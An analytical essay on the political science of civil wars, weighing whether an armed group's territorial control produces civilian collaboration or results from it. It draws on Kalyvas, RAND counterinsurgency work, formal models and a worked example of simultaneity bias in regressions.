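# Does Territorial Control Cause Civilian Collaboration in Civil Wars, or Follow from It?

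## The question and its terms

In a civil war, civilians tend to help whichever armed group controls the place where they live. They give it food, shelter and labour, join it, and tell it where its enemies are. Scholars mostly accept this pattern but disagree about its cause. Control may lead civilians to help, because they have little choice and some come to support the group. Or their help may allow the group to take control, because armed groups win the places where people already favoured them.

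In the mid-1960s, villagers in a part of the Mekong Delta held by the Vietcong, the communist rebels fighting the government of South Vietnam, might have brought the guerrillas rice and warned them when an army patrol set out from the nearest town. A visitor who sympathised with the rebels would have concluded that the villagers wanted land reform and believed in the revolution. A visitor who sympathised with the government would have concluded that they were frightened. In a village where peasants brought rice to the army, the same two visitors would have swapped explanations. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2006) describes this quarrel as a fixture of the American debate over Vietnam. It was hard to settle because conviction and fear can produce the same behaviour.

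### Who controls, who helps, who sympathises

The *incumbent* is the government or occupying power, and the *insurgent* is the armed group that challenges it. *Control* is the extent to which one side can establish exclusive rule over a place. Kalyvas counts a place as under incumbent control if government troops and officials can move around it safely day and night. He counts it as under insurgent control if the insurgents keep the government out day and night, so that the government can't collect taxes or draft young men there. In most such wars, a good deal of territory fits neither description. In the German-occupied Soviet Union, for example, some districts had a German garrison, but partisans could still raid them and take reprisals after dark.

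*Collaboration* here means any act by which civilians help an armed group, without implying blame. Armed groups would like everyone's complete and exclusive help, but in practice they seek active help from a few people and passive help from the rest. At a minimum, they want nobody to betray them to the enemy. *Defection* is collaboration with the rival of the group that controls the area. Some writers also count tax evasion or flight as defection. Kalyvas lists these as forms of noncompliance but reserves "defection" for active help to the other side, such as informing or openly switching sides.

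*Sympathy* is a civilian's preference for one side, whether or not the person acts on it. Sympathy and collaboration can easily diverge. A man in Mozambique told a journalist that townspeople would not necessarily report rebels who came into town, because the police were unpopular. When the journalist asked whether the rebels were popular, the man said that they weren't necessarily popular either.

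Active helpers are usually few. Kalyvas cites estimates that put militant supporters at around 5 percent of a population, though the political scientist Elisabeth Wood found that about a third of the peasants who had stayed in the parts of El Salvador she studied supported the insurgents. So "the village supports the rebels" often means that a few people do a great deal and the rest keep quiet.

### Why a tip is worth so much

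The dispute mostly concerns irregular war, which has no front lines and in which the weaker side avoids open battle and hides among civilians. Soldiers can outgun the guerrillas but cannot find them, which Kalyvas calls the identification problem. According to a CIA estimate he quotes, fewer than 1 percent of the nearly two million small-unit operations that American and allied troops carried out in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the enemy. In 1965 Peru spent more than $10 million to defeat about a hundred poorly armed guerrillas.

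Civilians can often solve this problem because they have seen, for example, who dug up a road during the night. In *The Empiricists' Insurgency*, a review of quantitative research on irregular war, Berman and Matanock (2015) explain why such information is more useful in these wars than in others. If one side has overwhelming force and lacks only a target, a tip lets it use that force. Knowing an enemy commander's location is of little use when two armies are evenly matched and he is in a bunker far behind the lines.

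Insurgents need civilians' silence for the same reason, and they also need informants of their own. Between 1942 and 1944 the French resistance lost more people to betrayal from within than to German action. Numbers matter less here than in an election. The Vietcong were content with one or two secret helpers in a government-held hamlet. A group can therefore lose control of a place because of what very few residents do, whatever the majority thinks.

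### Two meanings of "endogenous"

Writers on civil war use the word "endogenous" in two senses that are easy to mix up.

In statistics, a supposed cause is endogenous if the outcome shapes it, or if something else shapes both. Suppose a researcher finds that hamlets under firm Vietcong control supplied more recruits to the Vietcong, and infers that control produced the recruits. If the Vietcong gained those hamlets because the young men there were already keen to join, the inference is wrong, or at least too strong. A third factor could also explain the pattern, since remote villages might be both easy for guerrillas to hold and full of people with old grudges against the capital. Endogeneity in this sense is a flaw in an argument, and control is the variable suspected of being endogenous.

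When Kalyvas writes that support is "partially endogenous to the war", he means that the fighting itself creates support, destroys it and moves it from one side to the other. In the Guatemalan town of Cotzal, the army imposed a civil patrol that nobody wanted. According to the anthropologist David Stoll, the patrol became an institution of solidarity over time, so any loyalty the men came to feel developed during the war.

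The confusion matters because the two senses of "endogenous" belong to opposite sides of the dispute. Kalyvas means that control causes collaboration when he calls collaboration endogenous to control, whereas a critic who calls control endogenous is doubting that claim. Both can be right if control and collaboration each affect the other. If the war shapes opinion, opinions collected during it may already reflect who has been in charge, so researchers look for *prewar preferences*, often in the results of elections held before the fighting.

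### Hearts and minds, and the objection from RAND

The older position holds that popular support decides who controls a place. Austin Long's RAND history, *On "Other War"* (2006), traces its academic form to the early 1950s and a CIA-sponsored centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Scholars there thought that rapid economic change was breaking up traditional societies faster than new governments could cope. Insurgents stepped in with promises. They drew food and recruits from a disappointed population and set up their own courts and taxes, until the government collapsed or the rebels grew strong enough to beat it in battle. If that was the disease, the cure was to protect people, raise living standards, extend political rights and curb corruption. The label came from Sir Gerald Templer, who ran the British campaign against communist guerrillas in Malaya and spoke of winning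 the people's "hearts and minds". (The campaign itself was a good deal rougher than the phrase, and included the forced resettlement of villagers.)

In 1965, as American ground troops arrived in Vietnam, the economist Charles Wolf criticised this doctrine from within RAND, a research organisation that worked closely with the American government. *Insurgency and Counterinsurgency* (Wolf 1965) instead treats a rebellion rather like a firm, which needs inputs such as food, recruits and information at a bearable cost. Rebels can obtain these with money or threats, even from civilians who do not like them. Rural aid may therefore help the rebels, because a richer village has more for them to take. Wolf did not want to abolish aid, but he wanted the government to demand cooperation in return.

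He turned this into a book with the political scientist Nathan Leites. In *Rebellion and Authority*, Leites and Wolf (1970) argue that people choose sides by weighing what they stand to gain and lose, and that successful rebels know this. Such rebels organise well, use force selectively and make the government look certain to lose. To win, a government has to match them with good intelligence and equally selective force. Leites and Wolf accept that preferences matter. In a passage quoted in Arsenault (2020), *Revisiting an Alternative Approach to Fighting Small Wars*, they say that the more someone dislikes the rebels, the larger the reward or penalty it takes to make that person help them. They also accept winning people over as a long-run aim, but object that a government could lose the war in the short run while pursuing it.

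Colleagues objected to the argument. Constantin Melnik, who had taken part in the French war in Algeria, warned that badly applied force increases the anger behind the insurgency. Albert Wohlstetter read a draft and pointed out that, taken to its limit, the argument might imply that the government should make the population so poor that it had nothing left to give the rebels. He wrote that this would be bad in itself and might also reduce support for the government at home and abroad.

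Scholars still disagree about whether a government needs popular support to defeat an insurgency. In *Bullets Not Ballots*, Hazelton (2021) examines five campaigns often held up as triumphs of good government, including Malaya, and credits the victories to force against civilians and deals with rival elites. In an earlier article, *The Hearts and Minds Fallacy*, she calls this the "coercion theory" and argues that a government can win without broad popular support. Berman and Matanock defend an updated version of the older view. In their model, a government provides services, and civilians pass on anonymous tips because they would be better off if it controlled their neighbourhood. The tips then help it gain control. This is close to the purest version of the claim that collaboration leads to control. It rests on what they call a strong assumption, that neither side coerces or intimidates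 civilians. Their civilians are as calculating as those of Leites and Wolf, so the disagreement is less about whether people respond to incentives than about which incentives dominate when armed men live nearby.

### What Kalyvas claims, and what he does not

Kalyvas proposes that the more control an armed group has in an area, the more the civilians there will collaborate with it. He considers the objection that the cause might run the other way, and answers that control and collaboration reinforce each other. He rejects the view that control comes only from collaboration and never shapes it, as well as the idea that each side controls the areas where most people support it. One of his examples is Spain, where prewar politics outside Catalonia and the Basque Country was a poor guide to which side held which areas in the first months of the civil war.

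In Kalyvas's fuller hypothesis, some mix of prewar preferences and military resources sets the initial pattern of control. As the war goes on, control becomes more likely to override those preferences in deciding whom people help. He illustrates this with a hypothetical sequence. Insurgents take a village by force, or because people there like them, or both, and collaboration with them rises. The army then drives them out by purely military means, and collaboration with the army rises, even though the villagers may have preferred the insurgents. If the army stays for a long time, their preferences may eventually shift towards it too. Kalyvas stipulates the most important step, that the army's conquest owed nothing to local opinion, but this can seldom be assumed of real conquests.

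He does not dismiss grievances either. Mozambique's government moved peasants into new villages that they hated, and thousands of them joined the RENAMO insurgents to destroy those villages, but only once RENAMO had shut the army out of the area. Tanzanians disliked their own new villages just as much, but no armed group challenged the state there and no insurgency followed. On this account, grievances can turn into rebellion only where an armed group is there to challenge the state. The comparison is suggestive, though the two countries differ in many other ways.

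Kalyvas is less cautious at the start of the same chapter, where he says that military resources "generally trump" prewar preferences in producing control. This gives opinion a smaller role than the hypothesis he states a page later. Readers have tended to simplify the idea further. *The Enduring Influence of The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2023), a retrospective on the book, counts more than 6,000 citations and summarizes the proposition as control determining collaboration, which omits the feedback and the timing.

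Later research also suggests that the link between controlling a place and getting information about it is weaker than first thought. Kalyvas (2012), in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, reviews several such studies and accepts that they qualify his model. In the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, paramilitaries targeted individuals in neighbourhoods that guerrillas still largely controlled, relying mainly on intelligence from guerrilla defectors. The South Vietnamese government also obtained information from contested and rebel-held areas. A side with enough resources can apparently get some kinds of help without controlling the territory first. However, most of these studies were designed to explain patterns of violence, so they offer only indirect evidence about the link between control and collaboration.

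### What should happen when the army arrives

Suppose the army takes a village whose people voted for the left before the war and have fed the guerrillas ever since. If sympathy decides control, villagers will keep warning the guerrillas but not the soldiers, and the government's control will shrink to its own camp unless it gives people a reason to change their minds. Across the country, territorial control should gradually come to match the results of the last free election.

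Leites and Wolf would expect the villagers to change their behaviour as soon as helping the guerrillas became dangerous enough, even if their sympathies stayed the same. The old behaviour should return when the troops leave. Kalyvas would expect a similar change, probably with a delay while people work out whether the army means to stay. He would also allow for some change in sympathies after years of occupation. Election results should then predict control better at the start of the war than later.

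A British military attaché saw something like that delay in the Peloponnese in February 1949, near the end of the Greek Civil War. He reported that inhabitants were surly and suspicious for the first few days after government troops occupied a rebel area, but became much more helpful, especially with intelligence, once they realised that the soldiers intended to stay. This fits Kalyvas's argument. It also fits the hearts-and-minds view if, as another British report had claimed three months earlier, most people in the Peloponnese were anti-communist at heart and obeyed the guerrillas out of fear. In that case, the army had allowed people to act on sympathies they already held, rather than led them to act against those sympathies.

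Vietnamese refugee camps are harder to reconcile with that view. Louis Wiesner, summarising surveys of peasants whom the authorities had forcibly moved, found that the evacuations turned many of them into Vietcong sympathisers. Yet most refugees cooperated with camp officials, and on Kalyvas's reading the camps never became a serious security problem. The refugees' collaboration did not match their sympathies, much as Leites and Wolf would have predicted, and there was no sign of the later change of heart that Kalyvas allows for.

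The village of My Thuy Phuong comes closest to the imagined one. It was strongly pro-Vietcong when American and South Vietnamese forces moved in. Afterwards, a Vietcong member recalled, "most of the revolutionary cells died, and the people became divided". He had no motive to flatter the other side, so the decline was probably real, but it is less clear whether the villagers' sympathies had changed. If the soldiers killed or drove out the people who had organised the rice and the warnings, help for the guerrillas would have stopped even if nobody who stayed behind had changed their mind.

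## How control could win collaboration and how sympathy could win control

Once soldiers hold a village like My Thuy Phuong, they can shoot the rebels' organisers, frighten the neighbours, protect people who disliked the rebels all along, or convince everyone that the army is going to win. Any of these might get villagers to help the army. That help should stop when the soldiers leave if villagers have changed only their behaviour, but it may continue if they have changed their minds.

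In *A Theory of Irregular War I* and the chapter that follows it, Kalyvas lists seven ways control can produce collaboration. He does not sort them by whether they change preferences, but his examples allow a rough sorting.

### Seven ways to turn control into help

The bluntest way control could win collaboration is through coercion. A group that holds a village can identify its opponents, who then flee, die or change sides, while nearly everyone else complies. A Kurdish member of Turkey's village guard, a pro-government militia, said that people didn't really have a choice about joining. Asked about the homes of men who had refused, he replied, "Oh, they were burned." Coercion also includes conscription. Vietcong recruits were more likely to be conscripts in rebel-held areas than in government-held ones, so a simple count of recruits would overstate how many people in rebel-held areas had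 chosen to help.

Threats mainly change what people do, though Kalyvas thinks some who comply may also come to side with the ruler. A village's average opinion can also shift through *sorting*, which means that different people live there, even if nobody changes their mind. When Liberal bands forced Conservative villages in Colombia to "convert" in the 1940s, the most active Conservatives died or fled, which is an example of sorting, and the remaining villagers changed party.

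Control also shields helpers from the other side. In reports from occupied Ukraine, Germans stressed that villagers who might have collaborated had no defence against partisan reprisals because there was no garrison nearby. German soldiers had not yet reached some villages. In the Vietnamese province of Long An, many more people joined the Communist Party and its groups in 1960, after the rebels had got rid of the government's local "eyes and ears". According to Jeffrey Race, who studied the province, a great many people had already favoured the movement but kept their distance because the government was still present. Shielding changes only behaviour, and it works on people who already have some reason to help, so someone who believes that sympathy comes first could accept it without changing their view much.

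Monitoring makes disloyal behaviour harder to hide. An army that holds a village can register the inhabitants and check strangers. A German report of 1942 credited reliable mayors and local policemen with stopping new partisan bands from forming in places troops had recently cleared. A group can lose this advantage quickly. David Elliott's study of the war in the Mekong Delta describes how the government stopped receiving intelligence after the Vietcong neutralised its posts. Larger government units then had nothing to act on, and the government's agents were in more danger.

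Civilians also care about who will win, because the winner will be there afterwards to reward and punish them. During the war against the French, peasants in Long An could see that the Vietminh, the communist-led independence movement, slept in the villages, while the village councils slept in outposts among soldiers. An Afghan fighter said in 2001 that he had joined the Taliban because they were stronger, and was now joining their enemies for the same reason. Such expectations can change behaviour even if preferences stay the same. They also weaken the link between collaboration and local control, because news of a distant defeat can make people less willing to help the losing side in a village where nothing else has changed. Kalyvas replies that most information in such wars is local, so people often judge the whole war by who holds their own area.

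Benefits can also affect preferences. The Vietcong carried out land reform where they had control, rather than where landlords exploited peasants most. Rents were lower where the Vietcong had more control, and peasants near main roads and military posts paid much more. Some tenants who gained were presumably grateful, though others may have cooperated just to keep the lower rent. Kalyvas expects benefits to matter less as a war drags on and there is less to hand out. In the Mekong Delta, richer peasants fled and left land for the Vietcong to redistribute, but the danger that had driven them away also made the land risky and unprofitable to farm.

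When one group has ruled for a long time and controls what people hear, joining it can seem like the normal thing to do. Kalyvas calls this mechanism "mechanical ascription", a phrase he takes from Joseba Zulaika's work on the Basque village of Itziar. Young men there could in theory choose between two sides in the Spanish Civil War, but all except a few who followed politics closely simply obeyed the official army. In many areas of South Vietnam, the Vietcong had been the effective government for more than twenty years. Ascription shapes preferences, mostly by forming the views of people too young to have held others. Families then reinforce it, since parents tend to support the army their children are in. Kalyvas also cites a housing estate in Coalisland, Northern Ireland, where joining the IRA was "the obvious career move" for a young man. That example fits poorly because British forces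 could and did operate in Coalisland, so the IRA did not control it by Kalyvas's own definition.

Finally, control can give a place a reputation for supporting the side that holds it, and that reputation can then come true. During the Second World War, Filipino guerrillas on the island of Leyte assumed that people in Tacloban were pro-Japanese because the town had a Japanese garrison. Some said they would kill any Tacloban man they caught. The inhabitants came to fear and dislike the guerrillas, so in this case the guerrillas' violence changed people's actual preferences.

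Kalyvas includes a town in northern Spain under the same heading. It was deeply divided before the civil war, and fell in the Nationalist zone once the war began. The Nationalists drafted its young men whatever their families' politics, and most of the local Republican leaders were gone within days. The number of residents who skipped their Easter duties, a rough sign of opposition to the Nationalists, fell from 302 in 1936 to 58 in 1937. Kalyvas attributes this initial drop to repression and fear, and it was too fast to be read as a change of heart. But the next generation was united and Nationalist. Some of that may be sorting too, since the Republican leaders were no longer there to pass on their politics.

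### What changes first, and what may change last

In Kalyvas's hypothetical village, the insurgents hold control at t1 and collaboration with them rises at t2. The army retakes the village at t3, collaboration with the army follows at t4, and preferences "may possibly" shift at t5.

Threats and protection can affect behaviour within days, whereas ascription may take a generation. In Peru's Ene Valley, the Shining Path insurgents took control in 1988 and the population "joined" them. The army began retaking the valley in 1991, and the same peasants joined militias to fight the rebels. This case fits the steps from t1 to t4 well but provides little evidence about t5, because the peasants may have disliked the Shining Path throughout and waited until it was safe to act.

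Kalyvas stipulates that the army wins by military means alone, so nothing the villagers do at t2 affects who wins at t3. In a real war, they might warn the insurgents that the army is coming, or tell the army where the insurgents sleep, and either could change the outcome of the battle. Kalyvas leaves this feedback out of his example to make the effect of control on collaboration easier to see.

He defends this emphasis by pointing out that governments tend to hold towns, plains and main roads, while insurgents hold mountains and other rough country. Political preferences don't determine terrain, so Kalyvas thinks the direction of causality "seems obvious". His best evidence comes from places where the terrain favored one side and local politics favored the other. In the Peloponnese, the right did better in the mountains and the left did better in the plains and towns in elections before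 and after the war, but the pattern reversed during the war. When communist guerrillas attacked Edessa, a Greek town known for its left-wing politics, the inhabitants did not help them.

These cases are good evidence that a favourable electorate isn't enough to hold a town against a stronger army. They are weaker evidence that preferences hardly matter for control, because terrain may affect politics as well as fighting. Kalyvas raises this problem himself when he discusses Guatemala, where the guerrillas may have gone to Mayan areas because the Maya had grievances, or may have gone for the terrain and then persuaded the people who happened to live there.

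### How sympathisers win ground

Sympathisers can help a group take a place it does not yet hold. They hide its first members, feed them, and tell them which officials to avoid. This help lets the group survive long enough to recruit, attack the local police post, and scare off the officials who would have reported it. By then it has some control, so less keen people can help at lower risk. For a government trying to retake an area, the equivalent first step is a tip that lets its troops find the guerrillas.

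The telling cases are those in which civilians help an armed group before it can protect them. In the Mariri area of northern Mozambique, a local chief named Mahia, whom government policy had alienated, welcomed the RENAMO insurgents before they could protect him. Fear of RENAMO's rule is unlikely to explain his welcome, since RENAMO did not yet rule the area. But the insurgents also chose the area because it was far from towns and had thick forest, water and a mountain full of caves. Kalyvas, who takes the case from the anthropologist Christian Geffray, presents it as an example of the two causes reinforcing each other, which seems right.

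Vladimir Brovkin argues that in the Russian Civil War, an army of 100,000 could not have taken territory with 40 million inhabitants in three months unless those inhabitants resented the previous rulers. But an army can also advance quickly because indifferent people won't risk their lives for the old government, so the numbers don't show that the inhabitants welcomed the army.

### A model in which tips deliver control

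Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, built a formal model in which collaboration leads to control, and tested it in Iraq. The model is the original version of the account Berman and Matanock later defended. Its three players are a government that wants less violence, rebels who want to harm the government, and a community that knows something about the rebels.

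Before anyone acts, chance determines how strongly the community prefers rebel rule to government rule, and only the community knows the result. The government then decides how much to spend on public services and how hard to pursue the rebels, and at the same time the rebels decide how much violence to attempt. The community moves last because passing on a tip, unlike moving troops or building a clinic, needs no preparation. Berman and colleagues assume the possible preferences vary enough that neither side's actions can fully determine whether the community informs.

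Preferences can therefore affect who gets control, but they do not determine it alone. A community that leans towards the rebels may still inform on them if the government offers enough. Berman and Matanock also predict that people become less willing to help a side whose attacks kill civilians. They further predict that anything that makes anonymous tips easier, such as a mobile phone network, should reduce rebel violence, because rebels who expect their attacks to fail will attempt fewer of them.

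Berman and colleagues tested this using a programme that gave American commanders money for small local projects. They found that the spending reduced insurgent violence, especially when the projects were smaller and from 2007 onwards, when the American "surge" began. In the raw figures, though, Iraqi districts with more reconstruction spending generally had more violence, and Berman and Matanock report that commanders sent the money disproportionately to places where violence was likely to be worst.

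The result fits the model, but it concerns spending and attacks, so it does not directly show that the projects produced tips or that tips produced control. The timing could also fit Kalyvas's argument that aid programmes fail where a government lacks control. Berman and Matanock's own explanation is that services and security make each other more effective.

Their example of Anbar province is ambiguous for a similar reason. According to Berman and colleagues, people there had long been able to identify the insurgents, but were either unwilling or too weak to stand up to them. In late spring 2006, some local leaders decided to share what they knew with American and Iraqi forces. Violence rose in June and July, then fell steadily until the end of 2007 and stayed low. If the leaders had lacked the will, a change in preferences helped the government win the province. If they had lacked the strength,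 this may have been a case of shielding, in which they had wanted the insurgents gone all along and started talking once someone could protect them.

The model's conclusions depend largely on two assumptions. The first is that the community's underlying preference exists before the contest starts, so one side cannot create it by ruling for a long time. The second, which the main version of the model shares with Berman and Matanock's later account, is that civilians can inform without fear of reprisal. In a village where the rebels can work out who has been talking, even a strong preference for the government may produce no tips.

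### How much control it takes to stop a defector

By contrast, Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025), in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*, start with an armed group that already controls a place and a civilian who is thinking about leaking information to its rival. The civilian gets 0 for staying loyal, r for defecting and getting away with it, and −1 for dying.

The group's control, written α, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). An attempted defection sets off an alarm, and the group looks for suspects. With probability α it identifies the real defector. Otherwise it suspects somebody innocent, and the defector escapes. If the group kills whoever it suspects, the civilian's expected payoff from defecting is

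(1 − α)r − α.

This is positive only when α is below r/(1 + r). A civilian whose r is 1, who values a successful defection as much as they fear death, stops defecting once control exceeds 0.50. That threshold rises to 0.75 if r is 3 and to 0.90 if r is 9. The group therefore needs more control to deter civilians who sympathize more with the rival, but enough control can outweigh even very strong sympathy. In a village where r varies, collaboration with the rival declines gradually as control rises, and the civilians with the highest r stop last.

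Values of 3 and 9 describe fanatics, however. Someone who values defection a ninth as much as their own life has a threshold of only 0.10. But the group must also be willing to kill at that level of control, and it may not be, because with so little information it would nearly always kill the wrong person. In the model, the group punishes suspects only when α exceeds c/(s + c), where s is its loss from a successful defection and c is its extra loss from killing an innocent person. If s is 0.4 and c is 0.25, as in one of the paper's worked cases, α must exceed about 0.38. Below that level the group doesn't punish suspects, so even a lukewarm sympathiser can defect safely.

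Kikuta and colleagues note that r can stand for any motive, including sympathy, money, private grudges and blackmail. In their case study of Sri Lanka, a gardener in Colombo helped the Tamil Tigers, the separatist rebels, to assassinate the foreign minister in 2005. A rebel contact had told him that he would face "drastic consequences" if he did not cooperate. If r includes threats from the rival, it depends partly on how far the rival can reach, which is close to depending on control.

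Kikuta and colleagues also assume the step that Kalyvas's critics would most want to see proved, that better control brings better information. They build it into the model by setting the chance of catching the right person equal to α "for simplicity". But the later studies that Kalyvas accepted as qualifications to his theory found that armed groups got information from places they did not control. The civilian's r is also fixed, so the model covers Kalyvas's timeline up to t4 but cannot cover t5.

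### When armed groups bargain over territory

So far, the model has taken the level of control as given. Kikuta and colleagues then let the two armed groups bargain over it. When the rival arrives, the group in control offers to share the place or give it up. If the rival refuses, they fight a damaging battle and the winner takes the whole place. The groups can strike a bargain without holding talks. In the Vietnamese village of Binh Nghia, the government's militia ruled by day and the Vietcong collected taxes at night, and each side left the other alone as long as the arrangement suited both. In one dataset on Africa, 34 percent of territorial transfers were non-violent.

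A group that shares a village with its rival avoids a battle but has only partial control. Under partial control, civilians defect and the group kills those it suspects of defecting. A group roughly as strong as its rival therefore has to choose between fighting the rival and killing civilians. It fights for full control if it expects a battle to work better, and otherwise shares the village and kills.

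A commander with good informers may tolerate the rebels' presence in his district and kill the people who help them, while a commander without informers may attack the rebels instead. A researcher comparing their districts would find shared control and many killings in the first and, if the attack succeeded, full control and few killings in the second. But the first commander both shared control and killed because he was confident that killing would work, so the comparison doesn't show that shared control causes killings. Kikuta and colleagues call this selection bias, and argue that earlier regressions, including those of Kalyvas, exaggerate the effect of middling control on violence.

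Kikuta and colleagues reanalysed data that Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher had used in 2009, covering 12,532 South Vietnamese hamlets in the second half of 1969. The data don't measure how well the Vietcong expected killing to work, so Kikuta and colleagues calculated how strong this hidden factor would have to be to undermine the finding that Vietcong killings peaked where the group had incomplete control. The finding would no longer be safe if the factor predicted killings at least as well as contested control did, and they suspect that it does. They haven't measured it, so their analysis shows only that the earlier finding could be wrong.

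The criticism is about violence and does not necessarily apply to studies of civilian help. But the equations imply that sympathy helps determine who controls what, even in a model built on Kalyvas's theory. The more civilians want to defect, the more control the group needs to deter them, and the stronger it must be to get that much control without a battle. If s is 0.4 and a battle lowers the rival's payoff by 0.1, the group needs a better than 57 percent chance of winning a battle when r is 1, and better than 86 percent when r is 9.

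Kikuta and colleagues' preliminary discussion paper fixes each side's chance of winning a battle in advance, and they acknowledge that this leaves out the effect of tips and recruits from civilians. They suggest reversing the order, so that civilians choose first and their choices determine military strength, but leave that version for later work. That version would restore the feedback missing from Kalyvas's timeline.

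### If loyalties never change

*Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress, 2011) treats loyalty as fixed. It adapts Frederick Lanchester's early twentieth-century equations for how two armies wear each other down. In this version, everyone supports one of two armies, Blue or Red, and continues to do so even when the other occupies their territory. Each army captures territory from the other faster where the inhabitants support it.

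Whether Blue wins the whole country depends on how well it fights in areas that support Red. Blue wins if the rate at which Red liberates these areas, divided by the rate at which Blue conquers them, is smaller than the number of Blue's supporters divided by the number of Red's. With 40 percent of the population behind it, Blue needs a ratio below 0.67, so it has to conquer these areas considerably faster than Red liberates them. With 60 percent, any ratio below 1.5 is enough. The initial size of the forces doesn't affect who wins, provided each army starts with a foothold among its own supporters.

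When neither side meets its condition for victory, the war settles into a stalemate. If both armies fight much better among friends than among enemies, each ends up holding mainly the areas that support it. For example, if Blue has 40 percent support and the ratio is 10 on both sides, Blue controls about 38 percent of the population. The map of control then matches the map of opinion, a pattern that Kalyvas says is missing from real civil wars. The model produces this pattern because Atkinson and colleagues assume that occupation changes nobody's mind and that local support makes an army fight better. The model also has no terrain, so it cannot be used to compare the effects of sympathy and geography.

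An extension relaxes the first assumption by adding an "opportunistic population", whose support drifts towards whichever side controls more people. This makes the stalemate unstable. A small advantage brings more support, which brings more territory, until one side eventually controls the whole country and has everyone's support. Where the war starts now matters a great deal, though it hardly mattered when loyalties were fixed.

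Atkinson and colleagues could not find reliable data to test either version. In June 2011 they used the fixed-loyalty model to suggest that Libya was heading for a long stalemate unless foreign forces helped the rebels in areas that supported the regime. The rebels took Tripoli that August. One war can't show which version is right, especially when NATO aircraft were involved, but sudden collapses like this look more like the opportunistic version. Long wars with stable front lines or zones look more like the fixed-loyalty version, though mountains or foreign aid could also hold a line in place.

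A survey might not distinguish the two versions, because people would support whoever ruled them in both. Most would do so in an entrenched stalemate with fixed loyalties because each army had kept its supporters, and everyone would do so after an opportunistic victory because they had followed the winner.

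## Why a correlation cannot show the direction of cause

In April 1964 the American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote that the Saigon government probably had the allegiance of no more than 30 percent of the people and controlled not much more than a quarter of the country, even in daylight. Kalyvas quotes the remark in the chapter after *A Theory of Irregular War I* and suggests that Lippmann may have missed the connection between the two similar figures. There probably was a connection, but the figures would look the same whether people had withdrawn their allegiance because the government could not reach them or the government had lost the countryside because few people there had ever supported it.

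### Two equations and one slope

A small model makes the difficulty exact. Suppose a researcher scores many villages for how firmly the government controls them and how much the inhabitants help it, and that two equations generate the scores:

collaboration = a × control + prior sympathy

control = b × collaboration + military strength

Here *a* is the effect of control on collaboration, and *b* is the effect of collaboration on control. Kalyvas's theory requires *a* to be clearly above zero. In the purest hearts-and-minds account, *a* is zero and *b* is large. Military strength means whatever the army brings from outside, such as troops and helicopters.

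Assume that sympathy and strength are unrelated to each other and vary equally from village to village. The researcher, who can see neither of them, plots collaboration against control and fits a straight line. Its slope, the average rise in collaboration for each extra unit of control, is

(a + b)/(1 + b²).

Solving the equations together gives control as (strength + b × sympathy)/(1 − ab) and collaboration as (sympathy + a × strength)/(1 − ab). The slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of control. The covariance is proportional to a + b and the variance to 1 + b², with the same constant, so the slope is (a + b)/(1 + b²).

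If a is 0.3 and b is 0.6, the slope is 0.9/1.36, or 0.66, more than twice the true effect of control. If a is 0, so that control has no effect on collaboration, the slope is still 0.44. A researcher could easily mistake this strong pattern for evidence that control increases collaboration.

Surveying more villages would not show the direction of cause. It would only measure the same three relevant numbers more precisely: how much control varies, how much collaboration varies, and how closely they move together. Three numbers are not enough to determine the equations' four unknowns, which are a, b and the variances of sympathy and strength. The three numbers would be the same if a were 0, b were 0.83 and sympathy had about 1.8 times the variance of strength, or if b were 0 and a were 0.66, with suitable variances.

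Economists met this problem long ago in markets, where price and the quantity people buy affect each other. *Labour by Design* (2022) explains that a simple regression of quantity on price estimates a mixture of the demand and supply curves that is hard to interpret. The solution is to find cases where one curve shifts and the other doesn't, an approach that *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) traces to Wright's work on supply and demand. A bad harvest, for example, shifts the supply of wheat but not the demand for it, so the resulting prices and quantities trace out the demand curve.

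In a civil war, the equivalent of the bad harvest is a change in military strength alone. If two villages have identical sympathies but one has a garrison that is stronger by one unit, then with a at 0.3 and b at 0.6, that village's control score is 1.22 higher and its collaboration score 0.37 higher. The ratio of the collaboration difference to the control difference is 0.30, which equals a, the effect of control on collaboration, because feedback enlarges both differences in the same proportion. For villages that differ only in sympathy, the ratio is 1/b, or 1.67, which reflects the effect of collaboration on control. The slope of 0.66 is a weighted average of 0.30 and 1.67.

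Researchers therefore need to find differences in control that local opinion did not cause. In *Instrumental Variables*, Imbens (2014) contrasts two traditions. Statisticians started from farm experiments, in which the researcher randomly assigns fertilisers to plots, while economists started from people who choose their own treatment, often because they expect to benefit from it. Armed groups fit the second tradition because they pick the villages they think they can hold, and sometimes bargain with each other over who gets which.

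### Roads, departures and rumours

A *confounder*, a third factor that affects both control and collaboration, can also produce a misleading slope. Roads are an obvious candidate. A British officer in occupied Greece noticed that Macedonian villages with "the misfortune" to lie near main roads tended to collaborate with the Germans. A road brings patrols, but it may also bring traders and jobs that depend on the nearest town, and these can shape what people want from a government. Distance from the capital works in much the same way.

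If a and b are both zero, control and collaboration have no effect on each other. But if nearness to the capital raises both by the same amount, and varies as much as sympathy and strength do, the slope is 0.5, and all of it is spurious.

Confounding can also hide a real effect. According to David Elliott's research on the Mekong Delta, "modernizing" villages near main roads were among the first to respond to the revolution's appeals, but were also more likely to come under government control. Because the roads increased both sympathy for the revolution and government control, a researcher who ignored them would underestimate how closely control and collaboration were linked.

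The usual remedy is to compare villages that are alike in everything except control. Kalyvas makes this point in criticizing the historian John Tone's study of Navarre during Napoleon's occupation of Spain, which contrasted the rebellious mountain village of Echauri with the collaborating town of Corella. Tone credited Echauri's resistance to its solid community institutions and Corella's collaboration to the character of its elites. Kalyvas replies that Tone should have compared Echauri with a similar village just outside a French garrison. If Kalyvas is right, that village would have collaborated despite its institutions. The challenge is fair, but the comparison works only if the French did not put the garrison there because the village was already friendly or already troublesome.

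This kind of matching also accounts only for differences that researchers have measured. Kalyvas (2008), in *Promises and Pitfalls of an Emerging Research Program*, criticises three studies of the war in Nepal partly on these grounds. He notes that geography may explain a correlation between poverty and killing, and he urges researchers to include territorial control in their analyses. This is good advice for explaining killing, but adding control to the regression doesn't help explain who collaborates and why, because the cause of control is itself in doubt.

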